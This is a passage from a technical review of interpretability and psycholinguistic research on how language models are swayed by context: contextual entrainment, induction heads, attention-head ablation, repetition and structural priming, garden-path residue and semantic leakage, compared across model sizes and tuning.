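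On the survey prompts, entrainment fell as models got larger. In Qwen3 it fell from 3.91 in the smallest model to 3.35 in the largest. Since the measure is an average of logarithms, 3.91 means that the prompt made each token about 50 times more likely (as a geometric mean), and 3.35 means about 29 times. This is a small decline for a 53-fold increase in parameters. A power law through 3.91 and 3.35 would have an exponent of about −0.04, compared with −0.33 for false statements in Cerebras-GPT.

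On the LRE prompts, entrainment also decreased with model size for true statements about another subject, but it increased slightly for false statements about the subject of the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France".

Liu and Chu also measured how the context affects sentences that do not appear in it. They use "distraction" to mean the change in a response's average log-probability when the context is added. The name is misleading because the change can be positive or negative, and only a negative value for a correct answer matches the everyday sense of distraction. When they write that distraction increases with model size, they mean that the context makes the responses they tested more likely, and that this gain is greater in larger models.

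They report such increases for two kinds of response. The first was a supportive answer to a survey question, scored after a prompt that argued in favour of a different survey item. The gain in Qwen3 rose with model size from 0.06 to 0.27, so each token became about 6% more likely in the smallest model and 31% more likely in the largest. The second was a sentence that neither appeared in the prompt nor answered the question, which for the survey they defined as the opposite opinion on the context's topic. The gain for these sentences was roughly 0.4 to 0.6 in each family's smallest model and 0.8 to 1.0 in its largest.

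An opinion makes its opposite more likely, probably because the two share a topic, a style and many words. Liu and Chu conclude that larger models rely less on exact copying and more on the general character of the context. The results suggest this but don't prove it, because sentences on the same topic also share individual words. Exact repetition also still had a much stronger effect, at 3.35 in the 32-billion-parameter model compared with at most about 1.0 for the opposite opinion.

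### The disagreement over false statements

The two studies of model size have similar results for related statements but not for false ones. Their results for unrelated sentences also suggest different trends, though the materials used for those tests were quite different.

| Context | Kukreja and colleagues: rise in one word's logit | Liu and Chu: rise in a sentence's average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
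| True statement about another subject | falls with size | falls with size |
| False statement about the question's subject | falls strongly | rises slightly |
| Unrelated sentence | rises slightly | falls slightly (survey opinions) |
| Random word | rises | not tested |

One possible reason for the disagreement is that logits and log-probabilities can behave differently. The margins for Cerebras-GPT allow a rough check. If the right answer and the false one were the only two options, the false statement would raise the false answer's log-probability by 1.29 in the smallest model, 0.62 at 1.3 billion parameters and 0.88 at 13 billion. On this measure most of the decline disappears, and the effect increases slightly above 1.3 billion parameters, much as Liu and Chu found. But the same calculation for Pythia gives a fall from 1.87 to 0.75, with no increase among the larger models. The choice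 of measure can therefore explain part of the disagreement for Cerebras-GPT but none of it for Pythia.

Averaging over a sentence's tokens could also hide a decline in the boost for the false word. In "Tokyo is part of France", only "France" is false. Suppose the sentence has six tokens, including the full stop. If the boost for "France" were 2.0 smaller in a large model than in a small one, and the boost for each of the other five tokens were 0.5 larger, the average would rise by 0.08 despite the large drop for "France". However, the true statements have the same structure, and their average fell with model size. This explanation therefore requires the boosts to change differently with size in the two kinds of sentence, which might happen because "Tokyo is part of" is a sensible way to begin the answer and "Paris is part of" is not.

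A more likely reason is how probable the wrong answer was without the context. As in the previous section's invented example, a wrong answer that starts out less likely can gain more in log-probability and still end up less likely. Liu and Chu interpret the slight increase as a sign that smaller models resist false statements more. If the real models resemble that example, the increase shows only that larger models gave the true answer a higher probability before the context was added.

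This explanation would also help account for the older families. In Cerebras-GPT, the right answer's lead over the false one before any cue grew only from 0.97 to 2.10, with no steady trend, so the starting point could not distort the comparison much. The lead may grow far more between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models. Liu and Chu plot only the changes and report accuracy only for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether larger models give the false answer less often.

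Finally, the models differ in training. Cerebras-GPT and Pythia are base models from 2023. Liu and Chu tested Qwen3 with its thinking mode switched off, and only the further-trained versions have that mode, so at least the Qwen3 models were not pure base models. Age alone is a poor explanation, since Llama-2 also dates from 2023. Scoring each word of the false statements separately, in both the older and newer families, would distinguish between most of these explanations.

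Kukreja and colleagues provide the stronger evidence on false statements, because the change in margin supports their finding and does not depend on the starting probability in the same way. However, their evidence covers only single words and two families of base models.

### How a model copies

Copying from the context happens largely in the attention heads. Each self-attention layer has several heads, and each one selects earlier tokens and passes on some of their information. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, 1,024 in total.

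The best understood copying mechanism is the induction head, the subject of *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. It works with another head in an earlier layer to complete repeated patterns. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, the induction head makes B more likely. For example, in the prompt "The capital of Germany is Munich. The capital of Germany is", it makes "Munich" more likely to come next.

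1. A head in an earlier layer adds to every token some information about the token before it. "Munich" now carries a trace of "is".
2. The model reaches the second "is". The induction head searches the context for a token that carries a trace of "is", and finds "Munich".
3. The induction head raises the score of "Munich" as the next token.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why this takes two layers. At first, "Munich" and the second "is" have no information in common, so a single layer could not connect them. The paper reproduces the mechanism in a very small model, with two layers of one head each, trained to predict an item's label from earlier item-label pairs.

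Induction heads copy words regardless of their meaning. Given a nonsense sequence such as "Category 40 ids node struction", followed later by "Category 40 ids node", a model will predict "struction". This explains how "Munich" can become more likely in the example above, and partly explains "Paris", which also follows "is". It doesn't explain "Telescope", which doesn't follow any of the question's words in the earlier text. Niu and colleagues therefore treat contextual entrainment as a separate phenomenon, which requires only that the word has appeared before.

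The mechanism also makes the size trends more surprising. A false statement that repeats the wording of the question is an ideal prompt for an induction head. If larger models differed only in having stronger induction heads, such statements should influence them more. In Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, they influenced larger models less, so something else in those models must counteract the copying, probably better knowledge of the right answer.

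### Finding the heads responsible

Niu and colleagues looked for a small set of heads whose removal would weaken entrainment. They gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B a switch that could set the head's output to zero. There are too many combinations of switches to test, so they learned the settings through gradient descent, the method also used to train language models. Gradient descent makes small adjustments, which isn't possible with a switch that is either on or off. They therefore gave each switch an adjustable score that determines how likely it is to be off in any one trial, and used gradient descent to adjust the scores.

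The search minimises the quantity

loss = z(distractor) − z(right answer) + λ · (penalty for the number of heads switched off),

where z is again the logit and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The first two terms favour settings in which the right answer leads by more, and the penalty keeps the set small. Because the heads are switched together, the method can find groups that act jointly, which a test of one head at a time would miss.

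For questions about capitals, the search selected 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. Niu and colleagues asked the model for the capital of Nigeria after giving it the false statement that Germany's capital is Moscow. "Berlin" and "Moscow" ranked second and fourth among the model's predictions with all heads on, but 53rd and 68th with the 36 heads turned off. Across all the test questions on capitals, the distractor's average rank was 1,757 without any context, 38 with it, and 1,290 with the context and the 36 heads turned off. Turning off the heads lowered accuracy on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation from examples by at most about three percentage points.

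These results show that the selected heads influence copying, but not that copying is all they do. The average margin between the right answer and the distractor was 10.76 without context and 7.69 with it. Turning the heads off while keeping the context raised the margin to 13.20. If this had only undone the effect of the context, the margin would have returned to about 10.76. It probably rose further because the search rewards any change that increases the right answer's lead, whether or not the change has to do with copying.

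Niu and colleagues found different sets of heads for different relations, from 30 heads for a country's language to 110 for the company behind a product, and concluded that entrainment heads are specific to the task. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* qualifies this conclusion. Jinghan Zheng and Jiajun Shi searched for heads in the same model using 19 kinds of relation, then tested whether heads found with one kind also worked for others. They report the share of the lost margin that returns when the heads are off, so 1 means full recovery and higher values mean the overshoot just described.

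A set of 80 heads found with a mixture of all relations had an average recovery of 1.46, slightly more than the 1.40 for sets found with the same relation they were tested on. Heads that the searches on single relations seldom selected had a recovery of 0.08. Much of the effect therefore comes from heads that many relations share. The relation still matters, because sets transferred better between similar relations, such as two kinds of part-whole relation, than between dissimilar ones.

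Irrelevant text can also affect an answer without being copied. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) ranks heads by how much they contribute to the damage from irrelevant context. None of the top twenty in Llama-3.1-8B is among the 36 heads that Niu and colleagues found for capitals. This alone proves little, since two random sets of these sizes would share fewer than one head on average. The heads' positions are better evidence, because 17 of the top twenty are in the last third of the model's layers, compared with 3 of the 36. At least some of the harm from irrelevant text may therefore come from a different part of the model.

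### What switching off the heads achieves

Liu and Chu adapted the same search to whole sentences. Their version stops once the model's original answer is more likely than the copied sentence, and it penalises settings that change the model's next-word predictions too much. Both features should limit the overshoot. They ran the search for 16 relations in the base and instruct versions of three models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For each model, they grouped the heads that at least 8 of the 16 searches had switched off into a shared set. These shared sets contain 2% to 4% of the heads.

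The table gives averages over the six models. The context here is a true statement about another subject.

| Heads switched off | Entrainment | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random heads, as many as in the shared set | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% |
| Shared set | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |
| A separate set for each relation | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |

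Random heads made no difference to entrainment, so the effect of the other sets isn't just a result of damaging the model. The shared set cut entrainment by almost half but also lowered accuracy without context by 2.3 percentage points. Most of that drop came from the base models, and Gemma-2-9B's base version lost 8.7 points.

Accuracy with the context recovered much less than the fall in entrainment might suggest. The context lowered the unmodified models' accuracy by 16.8 points. Turning off the shared heads raised accuracy with the context by only 3.8 points. Turning off the separate sets removed almost all entrainment but raised accuracy with the context by just 1.4 points, partly because it also lowered accuracy without the context. A fairer comparison is the gap between accuracy with and without context under the same setting, which shrank from 16.8 points to 10.7 with the shared heads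 off and to 8.6 with the separate sets off. About half of the gap remained even when the models had almost stopped repeating the sentence, so the context evidently harms answers in other ways too.

These experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so they do not show whether larger models use a greater share of their heads for copying, which could explain the growing effect of random words.

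### Base and instruct versions

Chatbot users normally deal with instruct models, and instruction tuning greatly reduced the loss of accuracy in Liu and Chu's tests.

| Model | Version | No context | True statement about another subject | False statement about the question's subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | base | 79.4% | 44.7% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | instruct | 79.2% | 73.0% | 55.3% |
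| Gemma-2-9B | base | 57.0% | 7.6% | 29.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | instruct | 80.8% | 74.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | base | 67.4% | 54.4% | 38.1% |
| Mistral-7B | instruct | 80.8% | 81.4% | 64.6% |

Llama-3.1-8B gives the cleanest comparison, because its base and instruct versions were almost equally accurate without context. A false statement lowered the base version's accuracy by 57.0 points and the instruct version's by 23.9. True statements about another subject did little harm to any instruct model's accuracy, but false statements lowered it by at least 11 points for each model.

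Unusually, the base version of Gemma-2-9B did far worse after an irrelevant truth than after a direct falsehood. A base model may not treat the question as something to answer, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that it believed or even repeated the statement.

Instruction tuning barely changed entrainment. For true statements, the average rise in the sentence's log-probability was 2.11 in Llama's base version and 2.14 in its instruct version. It went from 2.42 to 2.32 in Gemma and from 1.67 to 1.48 in Mistral. The instruct models nevertheless gave wrong answers much less often. A study that measured only accuracy might therefore have concluded that tuning had removed most of the tendency to copy, even though the sentence's probability still grew by almost the same factor.

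The benefit was less consistent on the survey questions. Liu and Chu checked whether a model's answer still leaned the same way after the model had read an opinion on another subject. Instruction tuning made the answers more stable in Llama and Mistral but less stable in Gemma. The direction of the opinion also mattered a lot. Averaged over all six models, answers that had leaned towards support kept their direction 82.1% of the time after a supportive opinion, compared with only 54.9% for answers that had leaned towards opposition.

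## Repeated words and sentence structure

The copying experiments put a cue before a question and measured its effect once. Psychologists who study language use more elaborate designs. In repetition priming, they show a person the same word several times and vary the lag, the number of other items in between. In structural priming, they test whether one sentence makes the next more likely to take the same grammatical form, even when the two share no important words. Researchers have run both designs on language models, and the effect of model size depends heavily on whether the model has been instruction-tuned.

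### Repetition with a varied lag

Ren and Wang tested seven base models and eight instruct models from five families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In their first task, the model sorts nouns such as "tiger" and "bus" into living and nonliving things. Each of 182 nouns appears four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words between appearances, and the earlier words and answers stay in the context. The measure is again a margin, here log P(right label) − log P(wrong label), and priming is its change since the first appearance:

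priming at appearance i = margin at appearance i − margin at appearance 1

A positive value means that repetition helped the model (facilitation), and a negative value means that it hurt (interference).

Repetition helped every base model. By the fourth appearance, the margin had grown by between 5.04 (Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters) and 6.89 (Llama 3, 8 billion), which multiplies the odds of the right label by about 150 to 1,000. The lag, or number of intervening words, had no detectable effect on any base model. In the instruct models, the change in margin ranged from +3.80 to −4.14, and it became significantly less favourable with lag in six of the eight, or five after correcting for the number of tests. In Llama 3's instruct version, each additional intervening word lowered the margin by 0.30.

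The second task uses sentences with a missing last word, such as "James had to see his doctor about his ___". The target here is "rash", but "back" or "leg" would also fit. For each of 21 target words, Ren and Wang chose four sentences that only 5% to 15% of people had completed with that word. They measured how much the target's log-probability rose after the word had completed one, two and three earlier sentences. This is similar to the copying test with random words, except that the word must fit into a new sentence each time.

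Only one family in the study, Qwen 2.5, covers several sizes. The table shows the total change by the last appearance.

| Parameters | Sorting, base | Sorting, instruct | Missing word, base | Missing word, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | +5.18 | +3.78 | +2.11 | +1.78 |
| 3B | +5.59 | +3.31 | +2.42 | +1.32 |
| 7B | +5.52 | +2.31 | +2.78 | +1.14 |
| 14B | +5.32 | −4.14 | +2.95 | +0.61 |

In the base models, size made little difference to priming in the sorting task but increased it in the missing-word task. The effect of random words also grew with size in Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. In the instruct models, priming fell with size in both tasks, so the gap between base and instruct versions widened with each increase in size. Each intervening word also lowered the sorting margin more in the larger instruct models, by 0.09 at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.21 at 14 billion.

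The instruct results seem to conflict with those of Liu and Chu, who found that tuning hardly changed how readily Llama-3.1-8B repeats a whole sentence. In Ren and Wang's missing-word task, tuning cut the effect in the closely related Llama 3 from 4.12 to 1.02. The different tasks probably explain this. Liu and Chu feed the model the copied sentence token by token, so after the first few words it only has to continue text it has already seen. Ren and Wang's models have to choose an old word for a new sentence, and tuning could easily discourage that without affecting the ability to continue familiar text.

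### What four sizes can support

The four models are unlikely to have fallen in the predicted order by chance. The second task uses the same four models, so it adds some support, but less than an independent test would. Ren and Wang's data are therefore decent evidence that tuning reduces repetition priming more in the larger Qwen 2.5 models.

The evidence for the reversal to interference is much weaker. It comes from a single model, with 14 billion parameters, whose sorting result is 6.45 below that of the next smaller one, while the earlier steps were only 0.47 and 1.00. A regression on the same data estimates this model's change per appearance at −0.97, but this is not statistically significant (t = −1.59). The model showed no interference in the missing-word task.

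Results from other families do not suggest a reversal at this size. Microsoft's Phi-4, which also has 14 billion parameters, had the strongest facilitation of all the instruct models, at +3.80. Mistral's instruct model, with half as many parameters, showed interference of −1.63. Ren and Wang do not claim that size explains the differences between families. Even the trend within Qwen 2.5 could partly reflect differences in tuning between the sizes.

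Interference also doesn't necessarily produce wrong answers. The published tables don't show whether it did so here, because they give only the changes in the margin, not the starting values.

### Removing the answers and the attention heads

When a noun appears again in the sorting task, the context already contains the model's earlier answer. The model could copy that answer, and induction heads are well suited to completing repeated patterns. Ren and Wang tested this by replacing all earlier answers with "..." and leaving the words in place.

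Priming in the base models fell to an average of +0.70, about 15% of its former size, so most of the facilitation depended on the earlier answers being visible. The remaining effect suggests that having seen a word makes it easier to classify, and a further test supports this. Ren and Wang taught the models to use the labels A and B, then swapped them. Three of the seven base models still did significantly better on words they had seen before, but none of the instruct models did.

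Removing the answers made the average effect negative in all eight instruct models. Ren and Wang suggest that these models predict an answer after each word, and that its absence acts as evidence against their earlier judgement. The Qwen 2.5 results do not fit this explanation very well. From the smallest model to the largest, the averages were −2.20, −4.00, −4.84 and −0.61, so the effect grew with size until the 14-billion-parameter model, where it was weakest. Removing the answers eliminated most of the interference in that model, when it should have caused more under this explanation. The models may also have been affected by how unusual a long list of words followed by dots is.

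The second intervention switched off attention heads. Ren and Wang ranked the heads in the Llama 3 and 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 pairs by how well each head's attention to a word's earlier appearances predicted priming, then switched off the top ten.

| Model | All heads on | Top ten off | Ten random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, base | +6.89 | +2.62 | +6.12 |
| Llama 3, instruct | +2.05 | +1.97 | +2.01 |
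| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | +5.52 | +1.84 | +5.21 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruct | +2.31 | +2.14 | +2.25 |

The base results are good evidence that these heads cause most of the facilitation. The instruct results are harder to interpret because attention to earlier appearances barely correlated with priming in those models. Ranking heads by that correlation may therefore have selected ones that contribute little to the effect, and other heads could be responsible for the priming that remains.

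### Are the two modes of processing real?

Ren and Wang describe base models as "automatic" and instruct models as "controlled". The terms come from a 1977 theory by the psychologists Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider, in which automatic processing is fast and hard to disrupt, while controlled processing is slower and depends on context. The two modes are an only partly convincing interpretation of the measured differences in facilitation, lag and response to head removal.

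The experiments have no equivalent of speed, since a model does roughly the same computation for every token whether or not it has seen the word before. The effect is also not very robust, since it shrinks by 85% when the earlier answers are removed. The instruct results have simpler explanations too. Ren and Wang mention that tuning may teach models to avoid repetition. People also often repeat a question in conversation because the first answer was wrong, so a tuned model may have learned to change its answer when a question is repeated. Only the instruct models received their prompts in a chat format, which could account for some of the gap.

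### The comparison with people

Ren and Wang also gave both tasks to people. The 40 participants in the sorting task, who saw ten of the 182 nouns, became faster with repetition, and their accuracy rose from 92.3% to 97.1%. The gain in speed faded as the lag increased. In the missing-word task, 38 other participants first read a complete sentence with the target word and later filled the gap in a different sentence. They produced the target 11.2% of the time without having read it, 28.4% after one reading and 41.7% after three. They still produced it 19.8% of the time at the longest lag.

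People were therefore like the instruct models in that the benefit of repetition faded, and like the base models in that repetition never hurt them. They differed from both in gaining more from the repetition of rarer words (131 milliseconds) than of common ones (87 milliseconds), whereas word frequency made no difference in the models.

Priming may fade for different reasons in people and models. A person's memory of a word weakens as time passes during the items that follow it. A model can attend directly to every earlier token, no matter how many came after it, so any fading must come from how the model weights those tokens.

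### Better predictors with weaker priming

In *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, JP Cacioli trained 45 very small models on transcripts of adults talking to young children. Children who hear a new name tend to assume that it belongs to an object they have no name for yet, and Cacioli tested whether a model could learn a similar habit of exclusion from text alone. A typical prompt is "there is a ball and a cup. that is a ball. this is a ___". If the models had learned the habit, naming the ball should make "ball" less likely at the end. Instead, it made "ball" more likely in every group of models, in 85% to 100% of cases.

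Predicting that a recent noun will appear again is reasonable given these texts. In the transcripts, a noun such as "ball" or "dog" appears again within the next three sentences about 36% of the time, because adults repeat names when they teach them.

Models that predicted the transcripts better showed weaker priming, as did larger models. Cacioli records priming as a negative number, so scores closer to zero mean weaker priming. The correlation with the priming score was −0.533 for perplexity and +0.434 for model size. The table reverses the sign, so higher values there mean more priming.

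| Parameters | 5 passes through the training text | 10 passes | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9M | 1.14 | 1.47 | 1.49 |
| 8.9M | 1.46 | 1.43 | 0.81 |
| 33.5M | 1.20 | 1.06 | 0.58 |

Priming fell steadily with model size only in models trained for 10 or 20 passes. In the smallest models, longer training strengthened it. Priming therefore probably weakens as a model learns the training texts better, which takes both size and training.

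Part of the decline may also come from how the effect was measured. The prompt mentions both objects, so a good model may already give "ball" and "cup" most of the probability, which leaves "ball" little room to gain. Cacioli's second test avoids this limit by measuring the margin between the two nouns as the prompt mentions one of them up to three times. Each extra mention raised the margin by 0.58 to 0.97 in the smallest models and by 0.98 to 1.16 in the largest, so on this measure larger models reacted to repetition at least as strongly as smaller ones. That would bring them closer to the base models in Ren and Wang's study, although Cacioli's largest model is about 45 times smaller than the smallest Qwen 2.5 model.

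### Structural priming and its early tests

English often allows two forms for the same event, such as the prepositional "The guest threw the pot to the lady" and the double-object "The guest threw the lady the pot". The psychologist Kathryn Bock showed in 1986 that people tend to reuse the form they have just encountered. Because the effect occurs without shared words, psychologists take it as evidence that the mind represents sentence structure separately from vocabulary.

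Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in language models. For a target sentence T of form X, and two primes P that have the same words but different forms X and Y, their measure is

priming effect = log P(T of form X | P of form X) − log P(T of form X | P of form Y).

Both terms concern the same target sentence, so the sentence's rarity cancels out. Across about 1.3 million pairs of sentences, the models showed structural priming. The effect was stronger when the two sentences were similar in meaning, when they were close together, and when the model had seen the structure several times.

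*Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair, 2024) also compared models of different sizes, and base models with tuned ones. The larger models in the sample showed priming that was more biased towards one of the two forms than GPT-2's, and repeated words strengthened their priming more. The differences between base and tuned models followed no clear pattern, unlike in Ren and Wang's later work on repeated words. Jumelet and colleagues warn that their sample is too small for general conclusions.

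In the inverse frequency effect, an unexpected form primes more strongly than an expected one. The effect bears on two theories of priming in people. One holds that a recently used structure stays active for a while. In its standard form, this theory doesn't predict the effect, as *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) explains, because the remaining activity should not depend on how surprising the structure was. The other theory treats priming as learning from error, which would produce the effect because a surprising form causes a larger error and the learner adjusts more. Both processes may operate together.

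### Structure, words and meaning in generated text

The early studies scored sentences that the researchers had written. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Giulia Pucci, Ruizhe Li and Arabella Sinclair had the models complete sentences instead. The prompt gives a sentence in one of the two forms, then the start of another, such as "The student sent the". A second, smaller model labels the form of each completion.

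Structural priming here is how much more often a form appears after a prime of the same form than after a prime of the other form. Pucci and colleagues compared completions that reused the prime's form with those that didn't, to see how much each group resembled the prime in words and meaning. The table covers primes unrelated in meaning to the new sentence.

| Measure | Gemma-2, 2B → 9B | EuroLLM, 1.7B → 9B | Qwen3, 1.7B → 8B |
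|---|---|---|---|
| Structure: prepositional form, percentage points | 3.9 → 7.3 | 9.2 → 9.7 | 3.8 → 11.2 |
| Structure: double-object form, percentage points | 3.5 → 7.3 | 3.0 → 6.2 | 4.1 → 6.1 |
| Shared words, in standard deviations | 0.83 → 0.87 | 1.14 → 1.01 | 0.86 → 0.87 |
| Similar meaning, in standard deviations | 0.55 → 0.48 | 0.70 → 0.57 | 0.44 → 0.47 |

In every pair, structural priming was stronger in the larger model for both forms. The measures of words and meaning had no consistent trend. Three families would all agree in this direction by chance one time in eight, so the structural trend is suggestive at best. Some of the differences, such as 9.2 against 9.7, are also well within sampling error. Pucci and colleagues do not present the trend as a result about model size.

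The program's labels add further uncertainty. Human annotators checked them for the smaller Gemma and EuroLLM models and for Phi-2, and found that only half of the EuroLLM-1.7B completions labelled as prepositional actually were. If the program makes fewer such mistakes on text from larger models, structural priming could appear to grow with model size even if it doesn't.

The lower two rows of the table show that completions that reuse the prime's form also share more words with it. This association does not show that the prime affected vocabulary. Some of the overlap is automatic because a prepositional sentence has to contain "to" or "for", so two of them are more likely to share a word. The models reused the double-object form 10 to 18 percentage points more often when the new sentence began with a person from the prime. This increase grew with model size in EuroLLM and Qwen3 but not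 in Gemma-2.

Pucci and colleagues' results on inverse frequency also seemed mixed. The rarer double-object form had the larger relative increase, but the prepositional form had the larger increase in percentage points. Comparing odds resolves much of this apparent conflict. In Qwen3-8B, a matching prime raised the double-object form from 4.0% to 10.1%, which multiplies its odds by 2.7, and the prepositional form from 19.6% to 30.8%, which multiplies its odds by only 1.8. The rarer form had the larger increase in odds in all seven models.

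### Structures that the model has had to abandon

In the sentence "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", a reader first takes "the deer" as what the man hunted, then has to reinterpret the sentence on reaching "ran". Linguists call this a garden-path sentence. In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) tested 24 models, ranging from 124 million to 70 billion parameters, to see whether the rejected reading still primes later text.

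After such a sentence, Ding compares two continuations with the same words:

L = log P("While the nurse washed the baby,") − log P("While the nurse washed, the baby").

A higher L means that the model is more inclined to read "the baby" as the object. A sentence without a comma could raise L merely by encouraging the model to leave out commas. Ding therefore also uses a version with the comma, and versions with a verb such as "slept", which cannot take an object. The residue of the abandoned reading is

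A = (L after "hunted" − L after "slept"), without commas, minus the same difference with commas.

A averaged 0.72 across the 22 models in the main test, enough to roughly double the odds of the object reading. This is 76% of the effect of a sentence in which the deer really is the object, so evidence that the reading was wrong removed only about a quarter of its influence.

| Family | Residue A, from smaller to larger models |
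|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.01 (160M), 0.39 (410M), 0.45 (1.4B), 0.48 (2.8B) |
| Qwen2.5, base | 0.86 (0.5B), 0.27 (3B), 0.90 (7B), 0.61 (32B) |
| Qwen3 | 1.16 (1.7B), 0.98 (8B), 0.78 (32B, tuned) |
| Gemma-2 | 0.65 (2B), 0.55 (9B) |
| Llama 3 | 0.82 (3B), 1.09 (8B, tuned), 0.52 (70B) |

The residue grows with model size in Pythia, both on this set of sentences and on two others. The other families show no steady trend. Qwen3's residue declines with size here, but on one of the other sets its 32-billion-parameter model had a higher value than the two smaller ones. The Pythia trend may only show that very small models form the first reading too weakly to leave a residue.

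The effect of one of Ding's controls depended more clearly on model size. "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods" contains the same string, "hunted the deer", but its grammar rules out the deer as the object. In the typical model, this sentence had about an eighth of the effect of the real garden path. The effect was reliably negative in seven models, most of them small, and reliably positive in seven larger ones. In Llama-3.1-70B it reached 45% of the garden-path effect. Some large models therefore responded to a sequence of words even when the grammar ruled out the reading it suggested. This resembles the growing effect of random words in the copying experiments.

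Ding also located the residue inside nine of the models. A model computes its internal representation of "the deer" before it reaches "ran", and doesn't revise it afterward. Ding replaced that representation with one from the version with a comma, where the deer is the subject from the start. This left 37% of the residue on average across the nine models. In the two largest, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, it left about 1%, although the margins of error are wide. Replacing the representations of the later words, "ran into the woods", did not reduce the residue on average.

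Those later words have a different effect. The more surprising "ran" was, the less the model expected an object when it read another garden-path sentence. Learning from error would predict this, while the residue fits the theory that a structure stays active, so both theories of human priming describe part of what the models do.

Ding's experiment is based on an earlier one that gave misleading results when applied directly to language models. In 2006, Roger van Gompel and colleagues had people complete fragments such as "While the nurse washed". The participants supplied an object 33.6% of the time after a garden-path sentence and 29.1% after a version with a comma. Llama-3.1-70B showed a difference of 17.6 percentage points in the opposite direction. The models had imitated the style of leaving out the comma and written garden-path sentences of their own, in which the verb has no object.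 When those completions were excluded, all 12 models tested showed the human pattern. The people had answered aloud, so punctuation could not affect their results.

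## Irrelevant detail in the prompt

In the experiments on copying and repetition, models repeated a word, a sentence or a grammatical form from the cue. An irrelevant detail can also influence what a model writes through its meaning, without any of its words reappearing, and can make the model fail at a problem it would otherwise solve.

### Semantic leakage

Given the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o wrote "school bus driver". In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) call this semantic leakage, where ideas related to an irrelevant detail in the prompt appear in the output. In another of their examples, the prompt mentions that a man likes koalas, and the output gives eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food.

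To measure the effect, they pair each test prompt with a control prompt that lacks the detail, here "He works as a". A separate program then estimates how similar in meaning each of the two outputs is to the concept "yellow". Each pair gets a score:

- 1 if the test output is closer to the concept than the control output is
- 0 if the control output is closer
- 0.5 if they are equally close

The Leak-Rate is the average score as a percentage. If the detail has no effect, either output is equally likely to be the closer one, so the average is 50%. It measures how often outputs move towards the concept but not how far, so a job only marginally closer to "yellow" than the control output counts as much as "school bus driver".

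Gonen and colleagues ran 109 such prompts on 13 models and computed similarity in three ways. Every Leak-Rate was between 61% and 86%. Two people who didn't know the purpose compared outputs from the 70-billion-parameter instruct version of Llama 3, and their judgments gave an average Leak-Rate of 66.7%. The automatic measures gave 71.2% to 77.3%, so they may overstate the effect somewhat.

| Similarity measure | Llama 2, base (7B, 13B, 70B) | Llama 2, chat (7B, 13B, 70B) | Llama 3, base (8B, 70B) | Llama 3, instruct (8B, 70B) |
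|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 66.8, 70.4, 71.9 | 72.6, 71.5, 75.4 | 69.6, 71.6 | 78.1, 76.3 |
| SentenceBERT | 64.9, 65.1, 63.2 | 71.7, 65.2, 66.8 | 65.9, 68.1 | 68.8, 71.2 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 72.8, 73.6, 75.9 | 77.8, 78.4, 78.2 | 75.5, 75.2 | 81.5, 77.3 |

These figures show no dependable trend with model size. The larger base Llama 2 models leaked more on two of the three measures, but only by 3 to 5 points for ten times the parameters. Instruction tuning had a much more consistent effect. The tuned version leaked more than its base version in all five pairs and on all three measures, although one difference was only 0.1 points. Gonen and colleagues suggest that tuning rewards specific, informative answers, which reflect the prompt more than generic ones do.

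Leakage is sometimes acceptable. When asked for a story about a child named Coral, GPT-4o set it by the sea, which many readers would consider reasonable. Leakage is less welcome when a user asks for a recipe and mentions that their pan is blue, and the model suggests blueberry pancakes.

### Leakage in smaller models

Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, expected small models to leak less because they have learned fewer associations. She tested four Qwen2.5 instruct models on the original 109 prompts and on 720 new ones about colours.

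| Prompts and similarity measure | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts, BERTScore | 69.3 | 75.2 | 83.0 | 74.8 |
| Original prompts, SentenceBERT | 77.5 | 79.4 | 73.9 | 80.6 |
| Colour prompts, BERTScore | 60.7 | 71.8 | 77.4 | 73.4 |
| Colour prompts, SentenceBERT | 61.2 | 69.6 | 80.3 | 66.4 |

The Leak-Rate tends to rise with model size, but in three of the four rows it peaks at the second-largest model, which has 3 billion parameters. Much of this peak is due to copying, as the model often repeated the colour it had just read: "The cake was topped with tangerine orange icing. The candles were colored tangerine orange". On prompts that mention one colour and ask for another, it scored 84% and 87% on the two measures, compared with 58% and 62% for the 7-billion-parameter model. On prompts that mention a colour and ask for something else, such as a job, it scored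 70% and 74%, much like the next smaller model.

Without the 3-billion-parameter model, the only consistent increase is from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The scores at 1.5 and 7 billion differ by at most about 3 points, and neither model consistently scores higher. Smilga also had to run the largest model compressed, which may have affected its results. The evidence for a trend therefore comes mainly from one very small model that leaks less than the others.

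### Stronger associations or better use of context?

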